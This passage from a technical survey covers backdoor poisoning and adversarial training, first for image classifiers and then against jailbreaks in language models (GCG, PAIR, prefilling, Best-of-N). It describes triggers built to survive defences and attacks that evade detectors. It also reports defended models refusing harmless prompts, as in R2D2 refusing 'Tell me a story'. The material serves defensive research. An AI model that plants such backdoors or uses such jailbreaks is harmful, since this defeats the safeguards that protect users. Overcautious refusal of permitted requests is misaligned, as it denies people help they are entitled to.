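Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020) made part of the comparison missing from the work of Weng and colleagues. Their paper, *Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models* (first posted as *AEGIS: Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models*), used dirty labels throughout and changed only the training method. PGD training had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10.

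| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square in one corner | 1% | 99.14% | 82.58% |
| Squares in two corners | 1% | 99.97% | 99.85% |
| Faint fixed pattern | 30% | 99.02% | 21.08% |
| Faint adversarial perturbation | 30% | 53.02% | 22.72% |

Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, the average success rate of backdoors was 75.86% with ordinary training and 67.83% with PGD training. Soremekun and colleagues concluded that backdoors are somewhat less effective in robust networks, but the effect varied widely between triggers. Visible squares remained highly effective, while the success rate of faint triggers on CIFAR-10 fell by more than half. On MNIST, the faint adversarial trigger's success rate rose from 25.3% to 59.87%. Each individual result comes from a single network, so some of this variation may be chance.

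The backdoors also had little effect on robustness test results. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with the single-square backdoor had 68.26% accuracy under PGD, compared with 68.64% for a network trained on clean data. This fits the formal argument that a network can resist small perturbations and still contain a backdoor.

### Detecting backdoors in robust networks

Soremekun and colleagues then used a side effect of adversarial training to detect backdoors. If someone changes an image by gradient descent until a robust network is confident that it shows a horse, the result often looks like a horse. If the "horse" class contains a backdoor, some of the results show the trigger instead. Their detection method, AEGIS, works as follows for each class:

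1. Take 500 random training images and change them until the network assigns them to the class.
2. Record the activity that these images, and real training images of the class, produce in the last hidden layer.
3. Compress the activity records with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data.
4. Count the clusters with an automatic clustering algorithm.
5. Flag the class if it has more than two clusters.

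A clean class normally has two clusters, one for the real images and one for the altered ones. A backdoored class has at least one more, for the images that show the trigger. AEGIS detected 11 of 12 backdoored networks and missed one with a faint trigger. It raised no false alarms on clean networks, but only three were tested. In networks with faint triggers, it wrongly flagged 11.1% of the untargeted classes. It doesn't work on ordinary networks, which haven't been adversarially trained.

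Soremekun and colleagues also reported that Neural Cleanse fails on robust networks, which seems to contradict the result from Weng and colleagues. But Soremekun and colleagues tested whether it could detect a backdoor, whereas Weng and colleagues measured how well a backdoor worked after the repair. A reconstructed trigger may be good enough for fine-tuning without being unusual enough for Neural Cleanse to flag the network. The studies also used different labels.

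### A trigger that switches robustness off

An attacker who controls training can make the network's robustness depend on the trigger. Liu, Khalil and colleagues describe one such attack, AdvTrojan, in *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*. The trigger alone doesn't change the predicted label, and neither do most small adversarial perturbations, but the two together almost always do.

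The attacker starts with an ordinary network, which is easy to fool, and trains a new network to do four things:

- classify clean images correctly;
- classify adversarial examples without the trigger correctly;
- copy the ordinary network's outputs on images with the trigger;
- copy the ordinary network's outputs, including its mistakes, on adversarial examples with the trigger.

The new network therefore behaves like an adversarially trained one until the trigger appears, and then becomes as fragile as the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, it classified 89.29% of clean images and 39.82% of PGD examples correctly. With both the trigger and a perturbation, its accuracy was 0.27%. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished network, because perturbations computed on a separate ordinary network reduced the finished network's accuracy to 1.37%. Forcing a particular wrong label was harder,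 with success rates between 52% and 87% depending on the class.

Liu and colleagues call this "fake robustness". A standard test such as AutoAttack would measure the network's robustness without the trigger, since testers would have no reason to add it. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a pattern that changes labels by itself, flagged none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

Liu and colleagues describe AdvTrojan as a data-poisoning attack, but it requires more control than the clean-label patch does. They poisoned 10% to 20% of the training examples and labeled each one with an ordinary network's full set of class scores. Someone who can only contribute photographs to a public dataset could hardly do this. More realistic attackers are an outside training company or someone who shares a finished network online.

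### Evidence from 2025

More recently, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, found a faint whole-image trigger that survives adversarial training. The trigger changes no pixel value by more than 8/255, and the attack leaves the labels correct. The trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that pushes many different images towards the target class. Random noise of the same size hardly worked as a trigger, even without a defence.

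Adversarial training had removed other whole-image triggers, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the attack's success rate only from 98.04% to 89.69% on a ResNet-18, and from 81.07% to 64.30% on a DenseNet-121. Xu and colleagues suggest that the trigger is so effective because it contains features of the target class. A network can't learn to ignore those features without losing information it needs to recognise the class.

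They report that the adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 62.24% accuracy under PGD. But if an 8/255 trigger fools it on almost 90% of images, its true robust accuracy at that budget can be at most about 20%. Either the PGD test used a smaller budget or PGD missed a perturbation that the attacker already had. If the training budget was also smaller than the trigger, it is less surprising that the backdoor survived.

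*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion, but its figures come from Manoj and Blum's MNIST experiment, so they aren't an independent replication.

### Results by trigger, labels and budget

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to reconcile when the experimental conditions are side by side:

| Trigger | Labels | Poisoning rate | Adversarial training | Attack success rate | Study |
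|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Clean | 5% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Rises from 64.1% to 99.9% | Weng and colleagues |
| Patch | Clean | 5% | ℓ∞, 16/255 | Rises from 64.1% to 100% | Weng and colleagues |
| Patch | Clean | 0.5% | ℓ∞, 12/255 | Rises to 100% | Gao and colleagues |
| Patch | Clean | 0.5% | ℓ∞, 16/255 | Falls close to 0% | Gao and colleagues |
| Patch | Clean | 0.5% | Spatial, 0.025 | Falls close to 0% | Gao and colleagues |
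| Patch | Dirty | 1% | ℓ2, 0.5 | Falls from 99.14% to 82.58% | Soremekun and colleagues |
| Patch | Dirty | 1% | Composite | Falls from 100% to 2.60% | Gao and colleagues |
| Blended picture | Dirty | 5% | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Falls from 98.47% to 4.56% | Gao and colleagues |
| Faint fixed pattern | Dirty | 30% | ℓ2, 0.5 | Falls from 99.02% to 21.08% | Soremekun and colleagues |
| Faint universal perturbation | Clean | 5% | PGD | Falls from 98.04% to 89.69% | Xu and colleagues |

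The evidence that adversarial training makes backdoors easier to plant is strong only for clean-label patches, and only with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training. These are also the usual defenses against adversarial examples, and the effect occurs at a perturbation budget of 8/255. A developer who trains a robust classifier on images from untrusted sources may therefore make this attack more effective without noticing. Adding adversarial warps is the best-supported remedy during training, provided the attacker has poisoned only a small share of the data and the developer can accept lower accuracy on clean images.

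## Can adversarial methods remove a backdoor?

Composite adversarial training tries to stop a network from learning a backdoor. Often, though, the network is already trained, and the developer suspects a backdoor but has only a small set of trusted images. Adversarial methods suit this problem because a trigger is a perturbation that works on almost any image, whereas an attacker normally computes an adversarial perturbation for a single image. An algorithm that searches for perturbations that fool the network on many images may therefore find the trigger or something close to it, and the developer can then train the network to ignore it.

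The main weakness of adversarial training on poisoned data is that it can make the network's response to the trigger more robust. Repairing the network with trusted images also avoids this, because every image keeps its correct label, whatever the search adds to it.

The trigger does have to be something a search can find, which rules out the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

### Reconstructing the trigger

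In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, searched for the smallest patch that sends every image to a given class. For a suspected target class t, they solve:

minimise over m and Δ: loss(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ), t) + λ|m|

Here Δ is the pattern and m is a mask with values between 0 and 1. The sum of the mask's values, |m|, is roughly the number of pixels the patch replaces. The first term is low when the network assigns the patched images to class t, and the second keeps the patch small. The method adjusts λ during optimization so that the network assigns more than 99% of the patched images to t.

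The search runs once for each class. In a network without a backdoor, turning every image into a "speed limit" sign should take a large patch. A backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class, so that class needs a much smaller patch. Neural Cleanse scores each class by dividing the distance between its mask size and the median size by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. It flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. Suppose the median mask size is 61 pixels, the median distance is 5.5, and one class needs only 12 pixels. Its score is (61 − 12)/(1.4826 × 5.5), or about 6.

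All six backdoored networks in the tests scored above 3, and the matching clean networks all scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes and one class in another network.

The reconstructed trigger sometimes differed from the attacker's. On handwritten digits, the original covered 16 pixels and the reconstruction covered 12 in the same place. In one face-recognition network, the original trigger, which the attacker had designed to excite particular neurons, covered 3,481 pixels. The reconstruction had a mask size of 311 and appeared in a different part of the image. Every reconstructed trigger worked more than 97.5% of the time and activated the same neurons as the original. A backdoor can therefore respond to patterns that the attacker never used.

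Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and that few classes are targets. If an attacker's trigger makes the network assign inputs from each class to the next one, no class stands out. Weng and colleagues had more success using Neural Cleanse to repair adversarially trained networks, although those networks also had a different kind of poisoning.

### One perturbation for all images

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, dropped the assumption about target classes. Their method, I-BAU, uses this objective:

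min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

In the objective from Mądry and colleagues, the inner attack uses a separate perturbation δ for each image. Here the attack must use one δ for all n images, as a backdoor attacker does. The attack raises the loss on the correct labels, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class.

A shared perturbation gives the attack much less freedom, so the defender can allow larger changes. Zeng and colleagues set the ℓ2 budget C to 10 and found that large budgets had no discernible effect on clean accuracy. This budget would cover a 3 by 3 patch, which has an ℓ2 size of at most 5.2 when pixel values range from 0 to 1. With a budget this large, adversarial training that uses a separate perturbation for each image would ruin the network.

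The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding δ and updating the weights, as in adversarial training. When Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times with an existing method for finding shared perturbations, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly and erratically. One reason they give is that Danskin's theorem, which justifies treating δ as fixed during the update, requires the worst δ, and the search rarely finds it. I-BAU therefore adds a correction. If H is the average loss, the gradient becomes:

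∇_θH + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_δH

The first term treats δ as fixed, and the second accounts for how δ would change if the weights changed. The second term vanishes when δ is at a peak of H, so it matters only when the search has stopped before reaching one.

In the earlier example with the loss θδ − δ²/2, stopping the attack at δ = 0.5 gave a slope of 0.5 at θ = 1, when the true slope was 1. The loss there still rises with δ at a rate of θ − δ = 0.5, and the best δ changes by the same amount as θ, so the second term adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and brings the slope to 1. In a deep network, the correction is only approximate.

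The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take several gradient steps on δ to raise the average loss over the trusted images, staying within the budget.
3. Estimate how δ would respond to a change in the weights, using a few rounds of an iterative solver.
4. Combine the two terms above and update the weights.

Zeng and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 networks with 20% of the training data poisoned, using 5,000 clean images for the repair:

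| Trigger | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 98.28% | 12.30% | 84.94% | 83.35% |
| Blended picture | 99.78% | 12.96% | 84.82% | 82.30% |
| Smooth whole-image pattern | 99.24% | 18.30% | 85.34% | 83.46% |
| Watermark | 99.96% | 3.42% | 84.92% | 83.58% |
| White square, each class to the next | 85.02% | 10.46% | 86.38% | 80.34% |

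Random guessing would put about 10% of images in any one class, so most of these backdoors had almost stopped working. In the last row, where every class is a target, Neural Cleanse reduced the success rate only to 82.88%. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU still cut the watermark's success rate to 4.00%, though clean accuracy fell to 76.9%.

The CIFAR-10 comparison slightly favours I-BAU. For each single-target attack, Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU's result at the point where its clean accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective competing defence, but a real defender would not know when that point had been reached.

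### Comparing a backdoored network with its repaired copy

Some backdoors have no perturbation shared across images. WaNet, for example, slightly warps each image, and the Input-Aware attack generates a different pattern for each one. A defender can go back to computing a separate perturbation for each image, but many of the adversarial examples produced by ordinary adversarial training have nothing to do with the backdoor.

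Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, narrowed the search for adversarial examples by comparing the backdoored network with the copy under repair. A trigger that fools both networks makes both give the target label, so the defender only needs to remove adversarial examples that fool the two into the same wrong answer. Wei and colleagues proved that, if the trigger lies within the perturbation budget, the backdoor's success rate is at most the risk from these shared examples plus the risk on any images where the trigger never worked. This bound is at least as tight as the ordinary adversarial risk.

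Their method, SAU, works as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored network and freeze the original.
2. For each trusted image, use five PGD steps to find a perturbation that fools both networks and makes their predictions similar.
3. Record the wrong label, ỹ, that the original gives the perturbed image.
4. Update the copy so that it classifies the clean image correctly and gives ỹ a low probability on the perturbed one.
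5. Repeat with new perturbations.

With the weights from their experiments, the copy's loss in step 4 is:

L(f(x), y) − log(1 − p_ỹ(x + δ))

The second term applies only if ỹ is wrong. If the copy gives ỹ a probability of 80%, the penalty is 1.61, and at 10% it is 0.11. The copy only has to stop repeating the original's mistake on the perturbed image, which is easier than predicting the correct label and reduces clean accuracy less.

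Wei and colleagues compared SAU with I-BAU on a ResNet-18. They poisoned 10% of the training data, then used clean images equal to 5% of the training set (2,500 for CIFAR-10) for the repair. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. The table gives attack success rates.

| Dataset | Trigger | No defence | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | White patch | 95.03% | 1.21% | 1.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended picture | 99.92% | 13.99% | 6.14% |
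| CIFAR-10 | Input-Aware | 98.26% | 63.36% | 1.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | White patch | 100% | 98.31% | 0.53% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blended picture | 99.71% | 92.96% | 0.06% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Input-Aware | 98.85% | 56.12% | 0.33% |

I-BAU worked well on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny ImageNet, even for the white patch. SAU did much better, though it modestly reduced clean accuracy. For the blended picture, clean accuracy fell from 93.47% to 90.96% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.03% to 50.30% on Tiny ImageNet. A network can still misclassify triggered images when the attack's success rate is low. After SAU, the Tiny ImageNet network correctly classified only 25.27% of images with the blended picture.

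SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the trigger. The changes made by WaNet's warping had an average ℓ∞ size of 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.172 on CIFAR-10, and SAU searched only up to 0.2. This can't be the whole explanation, because a white patch can change a dark pixel by nearly 1, and SAU removed the patch backdoor on both datasets. Perhaps a fainter patch still activates the backdoor, while a fainter warp does not.

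Ordinary adversarial training on the same clean images also weakened the backdoors. On Tiny ImageNet, the patch then succeeded 2.48% of the time and the blended picture 38.03%, but clean accuracy was four to five points lower than with SAU.

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, explain why such fine-tuning can work. When they ran untargeted attacks on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, most of the adversarial examples were classified as the backdoor's target class, whereas in a clean network they were spread almost evenly over all classes. In the backdoored networks, adversarial examples also produced internal activity similar to that of triggered images, so training on them with correct labels was much like training on triggered images with correct labels. The repair method based on this finding can start from a small dataset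 that still contains some poisoned images, which it identifies and removes during the repair.

### Filtering first, then training adversarially

*Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) presents A-ABL, a method for developers who control training but don't know which data are poisoned. It requires no trusted images. It relies on the fact that adversarial training suppresses faint whole-image triggers but not patches.

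An ordinary network that has learned a patch backdoor is very confident about images with the patch, so a tiny perturbation rarely changes its answer. The same perturbation fools it on most clean images. A-ABL uses this difference as a filter:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the data for 20 passes.
2. Attack every training image with five small gradient steps and a budget of 2/255.
3. Remove the images that the attack failed to fool, choosing the cut-off automatically from the distribution of losses.
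4. Train a new network on the remaining images with PGD and a budget of 8/255.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, the filtering in step 3 cut the share of poisoned images to 0.13% when the trigger was a patch. When the trigger was a blended picture, the share stayed at 10.04%, and ordinary training on the filtered data still produced a backdoor that worked 99.95% of the time. Adversarial training in step 4 removed this backdoor.

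| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training alone | A-ABL |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 1.26% |
| Patch, clean labels | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| Input-Aware | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blended picture | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| WaNet | 3.61% | 3.31% |
| Average of seven attacks | 59.19% | 3.00% |

Filtering barely changed accuracy compared with adversarial training alone. Average clean accuracy was 82.90% with filtering, against 83.42% without it, and accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack was 47.15%, against 46.65%. Defences aimed only at backdoors kept clean accuracy at about 88% to 91%, but each let at least one attack succeed more than half the time.

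The results depend on each trigger either failing the filter or being suppressed by adversarial training. An attacker who knows the method would look for a trigger that passes the filter and survives adversarial training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* describes a faint universal perturbation that might do both. It survived adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but it is unclear whether it would pass the filter.

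### When does the training loss reveal poisoned data?

Adversarial training can also help detect poisoning, because a high robust loss can be a sign of it. Manoj and Blum proved a result for linear classifiers that shows why. Suppose every clean example lies at least a distance γ from the boundary between two classes, and the trigger moves an example by at most γ. The attacker gives the moved copy the opposite label. For a boundary to separate the original from the copy and stay at least γ from both, they would have to be at least 2γ apart, but they are at most γ apart. No classifier can meet this requirement, so with enough clean and poisoned examples the robust training loss cannot reach zero.

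The argument needs strong assumptions:

- there are two classes, and neither is very rare;
- some available classifier labels all the clean data correctly, so the developer expects a loss of zero;
- the developer knows what set of changes the trigger comes from;
- the trigger does not change an example's true label;
- training finds the lowest possible loss.

The second assumption is a serious problem in practice. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks make many errors under attack even when the data are clean, so a developer has to guess how much loss is normal. Measuring robustness on test images doesn't help either if the trigger is too large for the perturbation budget. In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments, the adversarially trained network had 45.32% accuracy under PGD without poisoning and 46.28% with a patch backdoor that worked every time.

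Manoj and Blum also proved that, under similar assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to finding the poisoned examples. A-ABL is consistent with this result, even though it leaves thousands of images with the blended picture in the training set. Its final network doesn't predict the attacker's label for those images, so its loss on them is high, and a developer could use that loss to find them.

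### Delusive poisoning

Adversarial training has a firmer guarantee against delusive poisoning, which uses no trigger. The attacker slightly perturbs correctly labelled training images so that the trained model does badly on clean ones. In 2021, Tao and colleagues proved in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that the robust loss on the perturbed data is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the original data. If the attacker moved each image by at most ε, the original lies inside the ε-ball around the perturbed version, and adversarial training teaches the model the right label throughout that ball. In their experiments, adversarial training recovered much of the lost accuracy.

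The guarantee covers only clean accuracy. A year later, in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao and colleagues showed that an attacker can instead undermine robustness by strengthening fragile features in the training images. Suppose one such feature averages 0.03 for the correct class, and ε is 0.06. Adversarial training normally teaches the model to ignore it, because the inner attack can push it to −0.03. If the poisoner first raises it to 0.09, the inner attack can lower it only to 0.03, so it still points to the correct class and the model learns to use it. In unpoisoned test images, the feature averages only 0.03, so an attacker can reverse it. The defender can respond by training with ε above 0.09, but this lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

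### Does the backdoor survive without its trigger?

Most repair methods count as successful if the original trigger stops working. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this is the wrong test. In their view, poisoned training creates a region in the network's internal activity that leads to the target class, and many patterns can reach it. Some of those patterns may still work after a repair has disabled the original trigger.

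They locate the region by comparing activity in a late layer with and without the trigger. If μ_clean and μ_trig are the average activities, the backdoor direction is:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖₂

If the layer had two units and the averages were (1, 2) and (4, 6), the difference would be (3, 4), its length would be 5, and d would be (0.6, 0.8). The real layer has 512 units. To check the measure, Abad and colleagues took the layer's activity for 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and moved it along d without changing the images. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance the trigger would have moved the activity, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

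Their feature-guided attack is PGD with an extra term. It looks for a perturbed image x′ that maximises:

−L(f(x′), t) + β⟨φ(x′), d⟩

The first part pushes the prediction towards the target class t. The second part, weighted by β, rewards activity φ(x′) that points along d.

Abad and colleagues then repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 networks using two defences, BAN, which fine-tunes the network while perturbing its neurons, and neural attention distillation (NAD). The table gives success rates after each repair:

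| Backdoor | BAN: original trigger | BAN: new patterns | NAD: original trigger | NAD: new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended picture | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The paper's main claim is that alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after a defence has reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. For these two defences, the rates are lower, between 63% and 87%. Rates did exceed 90% in another experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned backdoored networks on the alternative triggers with correct labels and then searched for more.

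A high success rate alone doesn't show that the backdoor survived, because ordinary adversarial examples can also reach a chosen class. Before any repair, plain targeted PGD did as well as the feature-guided attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Backdoor | Original trigger | Feature-guided, 32/255 | Targeted PGD, 32/255 | Targeted PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 97.30% | 99.78% | 99.89% | 98.18% |
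| Blended picture | 83.98% | 99.53% | 99.67% | 96.99% |
| WaNet | 60.29% | 100% | 100% | 99.07% |
| Input-Aware | 88.32% | 92.36% | 93.63% | 22.34% |

At a perturbation budget of 32/255, plain PGD also did better for all four triggers on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Its success does not track the strength of the backdoor, since WaNet's trigger worked least often but PGD reached WaNet's target class most easily.

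Abad and colleagues reported no targeted PGD or feature-guided attacks on clean networks, so their results lack a proper comparison. They did apply the original triggers to networks without a backdoor and got success rates near chance, but this shows only that those triggers need a backdoor to work. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to PGD at 8/255, so they might well give figures similar to those of the backdoored networks.

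Abad and colleagues answer that their attack is tied to the backdoor because it follows the direction d. But d points towards the target class, as their own test of the measure confirms. An adversarial example that reaches that class by another route would therefore probably also move the activity along d. PGD examples showed similar, though somewhat weaker, alignment with d.

Comparing classes would be more informative. If a repaired network still has a backdoor, its target class should be easier to reach than the other nine, and easier than the same class in a clean network. Neural Cleanse already compares classes, flagging one only if its patch is much smaller than the others. Untargeted attacks are a rougher test, and their results conflict. Niu and colleagues found that adversarial examples were concentrated in the target class, while Abad and colleagues found that it was among the classes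 PGD reached least often. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, which may partly explain the difference.

A single pattern that worked on many images would also be good evidence that the backdoor remains, because this distinguishes a typical trigger from an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Abad and colleagues computed a new pattern for each image and left the search for universal ones to future work. Until someone runs these comparisons, their results are a good reason not to judge a repair by the original trigger alone, but only weak evidence that the backdoor remains.

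## Does adversarial training work for language and vision-language models?

Adversarial training makes language models much harder to trick into giving harmful answers, at least with the kinds of attack researchers have tried, but it also makes them refuse more harmless requests. It mainly targets jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

### What changes when the input is text

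A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding, but a small step along it rarely ends at another token's embedding. If "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1), a step might lead to (0.9, 0.2), which doesn't correspond to any token. The attacker therefore has to search through combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token endings for a prompt.

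No norm captures whether two prompts mean the same thing, because adding just the word "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning, and translation can preserve it even though every word changes. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models trained to resist optimised attack strings can still fail when someone rewrites a request in the past tense or in another language.

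The goal of the attack also differs. An image classifier has one correct label to predict for each image, but a language model can refuse or comply in many ways. Attackers usually aim for a particular harmful answer, and testers use another language model to judge whether the response actually helps with the request.

### Training on found prompts

The most direct way to adapt adversarial training to language models is to search for prompts that work against the model, then train it to refuse them. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, introduced an early version of this method called R2D2. R2D2 finds prompts with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to pick candidate token replacements and then tests many of them.

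That search takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example in R2D2, compared with 20 for their own method. They also found that the R2D2 model had partly learned to react to the style of its training prompts. It refused "Tell me a story" but accepted the same request phrased as a polite question, and it also refused harmful requests phrased as commands but accepted them as polite questions.

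### Perturbing embeddings and hidden activations

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided searching over tokens by letting the attack move embeddings to points that match no token. Embeddings are continuous, so gradient steps within a norm limit work much as they do on pixels. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), raises the probability of a safe answer under attack and lowers the probability of a harmful one. It also trains on ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model can succeed by refusing everything, much as the smallest MNIST networks gave the same answer for every input.

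Training five small models to resist such perturbations also helped them against real prompts, which wasn't obvious beforehand because nobody can type such a perturbation. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on one of these models without any attack, using a variant of the method, robustness didn't improve. Training with a single full-sized attack step worked about as well as training with ten, whereas one-step training on images often collapses.

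Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper, to the activity of the model's hidden layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into f, which turns a prompt x into hidden activity, and g, which turns that activity into probabilities for the next token. The training objective is:

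min over θ of Σᵢ L(g_θ(f_θ(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

where the attacker chooses each perturbation by solving:

δᵢ = argmin over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(g_θ(f_θ(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ)

Here yᵢ is a safe answer and ỹᵢ a harmful one. The attacker keeps the weights, the prompt and both answers fixed, and changes only the activity at the prompt's positions. The developer then holds δᵢ fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives the safe answer despite the perturbation. In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit.

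This attacker lowers the loss on a specific harmful answer, unlike the attacker in Mądry and colleagues' objective. The attack therefore has a clear goal, but the developer must have examples of the behaviour to prevent.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with refusal training that perturbed the model's embeddings and hidden activations. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three training runs. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

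| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The perturbations helped wherever refusal training had left room for improvement. Training with them took nine times as much compute and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The comparison can't separate the effect of perturbing hidden activity from that of perturbing embeddings, because the third model was trained with both.

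### Combining the two methods

The two methods protect against different attacks. Hu and colleagues showed this with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They gave it the opening of a harmful answer and had it write prompts that might elicit that answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the target model.

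They then trained Llama-3-8B on these prompts, with continuous perturbations, or with both, which they call distributional adversarial training (DAT). The table shows the share of 100 other harmful requests for which each attack succeeded at least once. "Best-of-N" makes many random changes to a prompt, and "inpainting" uses new prompts from the diffusion model. The "any attack" column also counts repeated sampling of responses to the unaltered request.

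| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Found prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Continuous perturbations only (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training only on prompts found by the inpainting attack mostly stopped that attack, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests. Training with continuous perturbations instead worked better against Best-of-N than against inpainting. Defending against attacks that change a prompt's exact wording seems to require perturbations, while defending against natural prompts unlike those in the training set seems to require more varied data.

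Hu and colleagues compare the second problem to Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust image classification needs more examples than ordinary classification. In support of this, raising the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%. The prompts' effectiveness also mattered. At a similar rate of compliance with harmless requests, the model resisted inpainting on 78% of behaviours after training on the 16 best prompts, compared with 39% after training on the 16 worst.

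### Refusing after a bad start

A classifier gives its answer in one step, but a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A model that almost always begins with a refusal may still be unable to recover if its answer instead begins with "Sure, here is". Training on a fixed refusal such as "Sorry, I can't do that" teaches the model how to continue that sentence, but gives it little direct guidance on what to do halfway through a harmful answer.

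Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, trained models on their own harmful answers to deal with this. Their method (ASD) works as follows:

1. Attack the current model and keep the prompts that succeed.
2. Have the model answer those prompts, and select the harmful answers.
3. At each token of an answer, compute the model's probabilities for the next token.
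4. Give a frozen copy of the model the original request and the same partial answer, and compute its probabilities too.
5. Update the model so that its probabilities move closer to the copy's.
6. Do the same for answers to harmless requests, so that ordinary behaviour changes less.

The copy receives a plain harmful request, which it is more likely to refuse, even partway through an answer. For Llama-3-8B, the copy also receives an instruction that the request is harmful.

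Akhondzadeh and colleagues proved a bound on how far the two can differ. Let r be the probability that the attacked model eventually refuses after a given partial answer, and r₀ the same probability for the copy. If K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their possible continuations, then:

|r − r₀| ≤ √(K/2)

With K = 0.02, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1, so if the copy refuses 95% of the time, the attacked model refuses at least 85% of the time. The bound isn't useful if the copy rarely refuses, and the training loss only approximates K.

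In October 2026, several defended models were tested with the same set of attacks. Compliance is the share of 250 safe XSTest prompts that each model answered. These prompts are harmless but resemble harmful requests.

| Model | Training | Broken by any attack | Compliance with safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent adversarial training | 96% | 52.8% |
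| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | ASD | 8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 84.0% |
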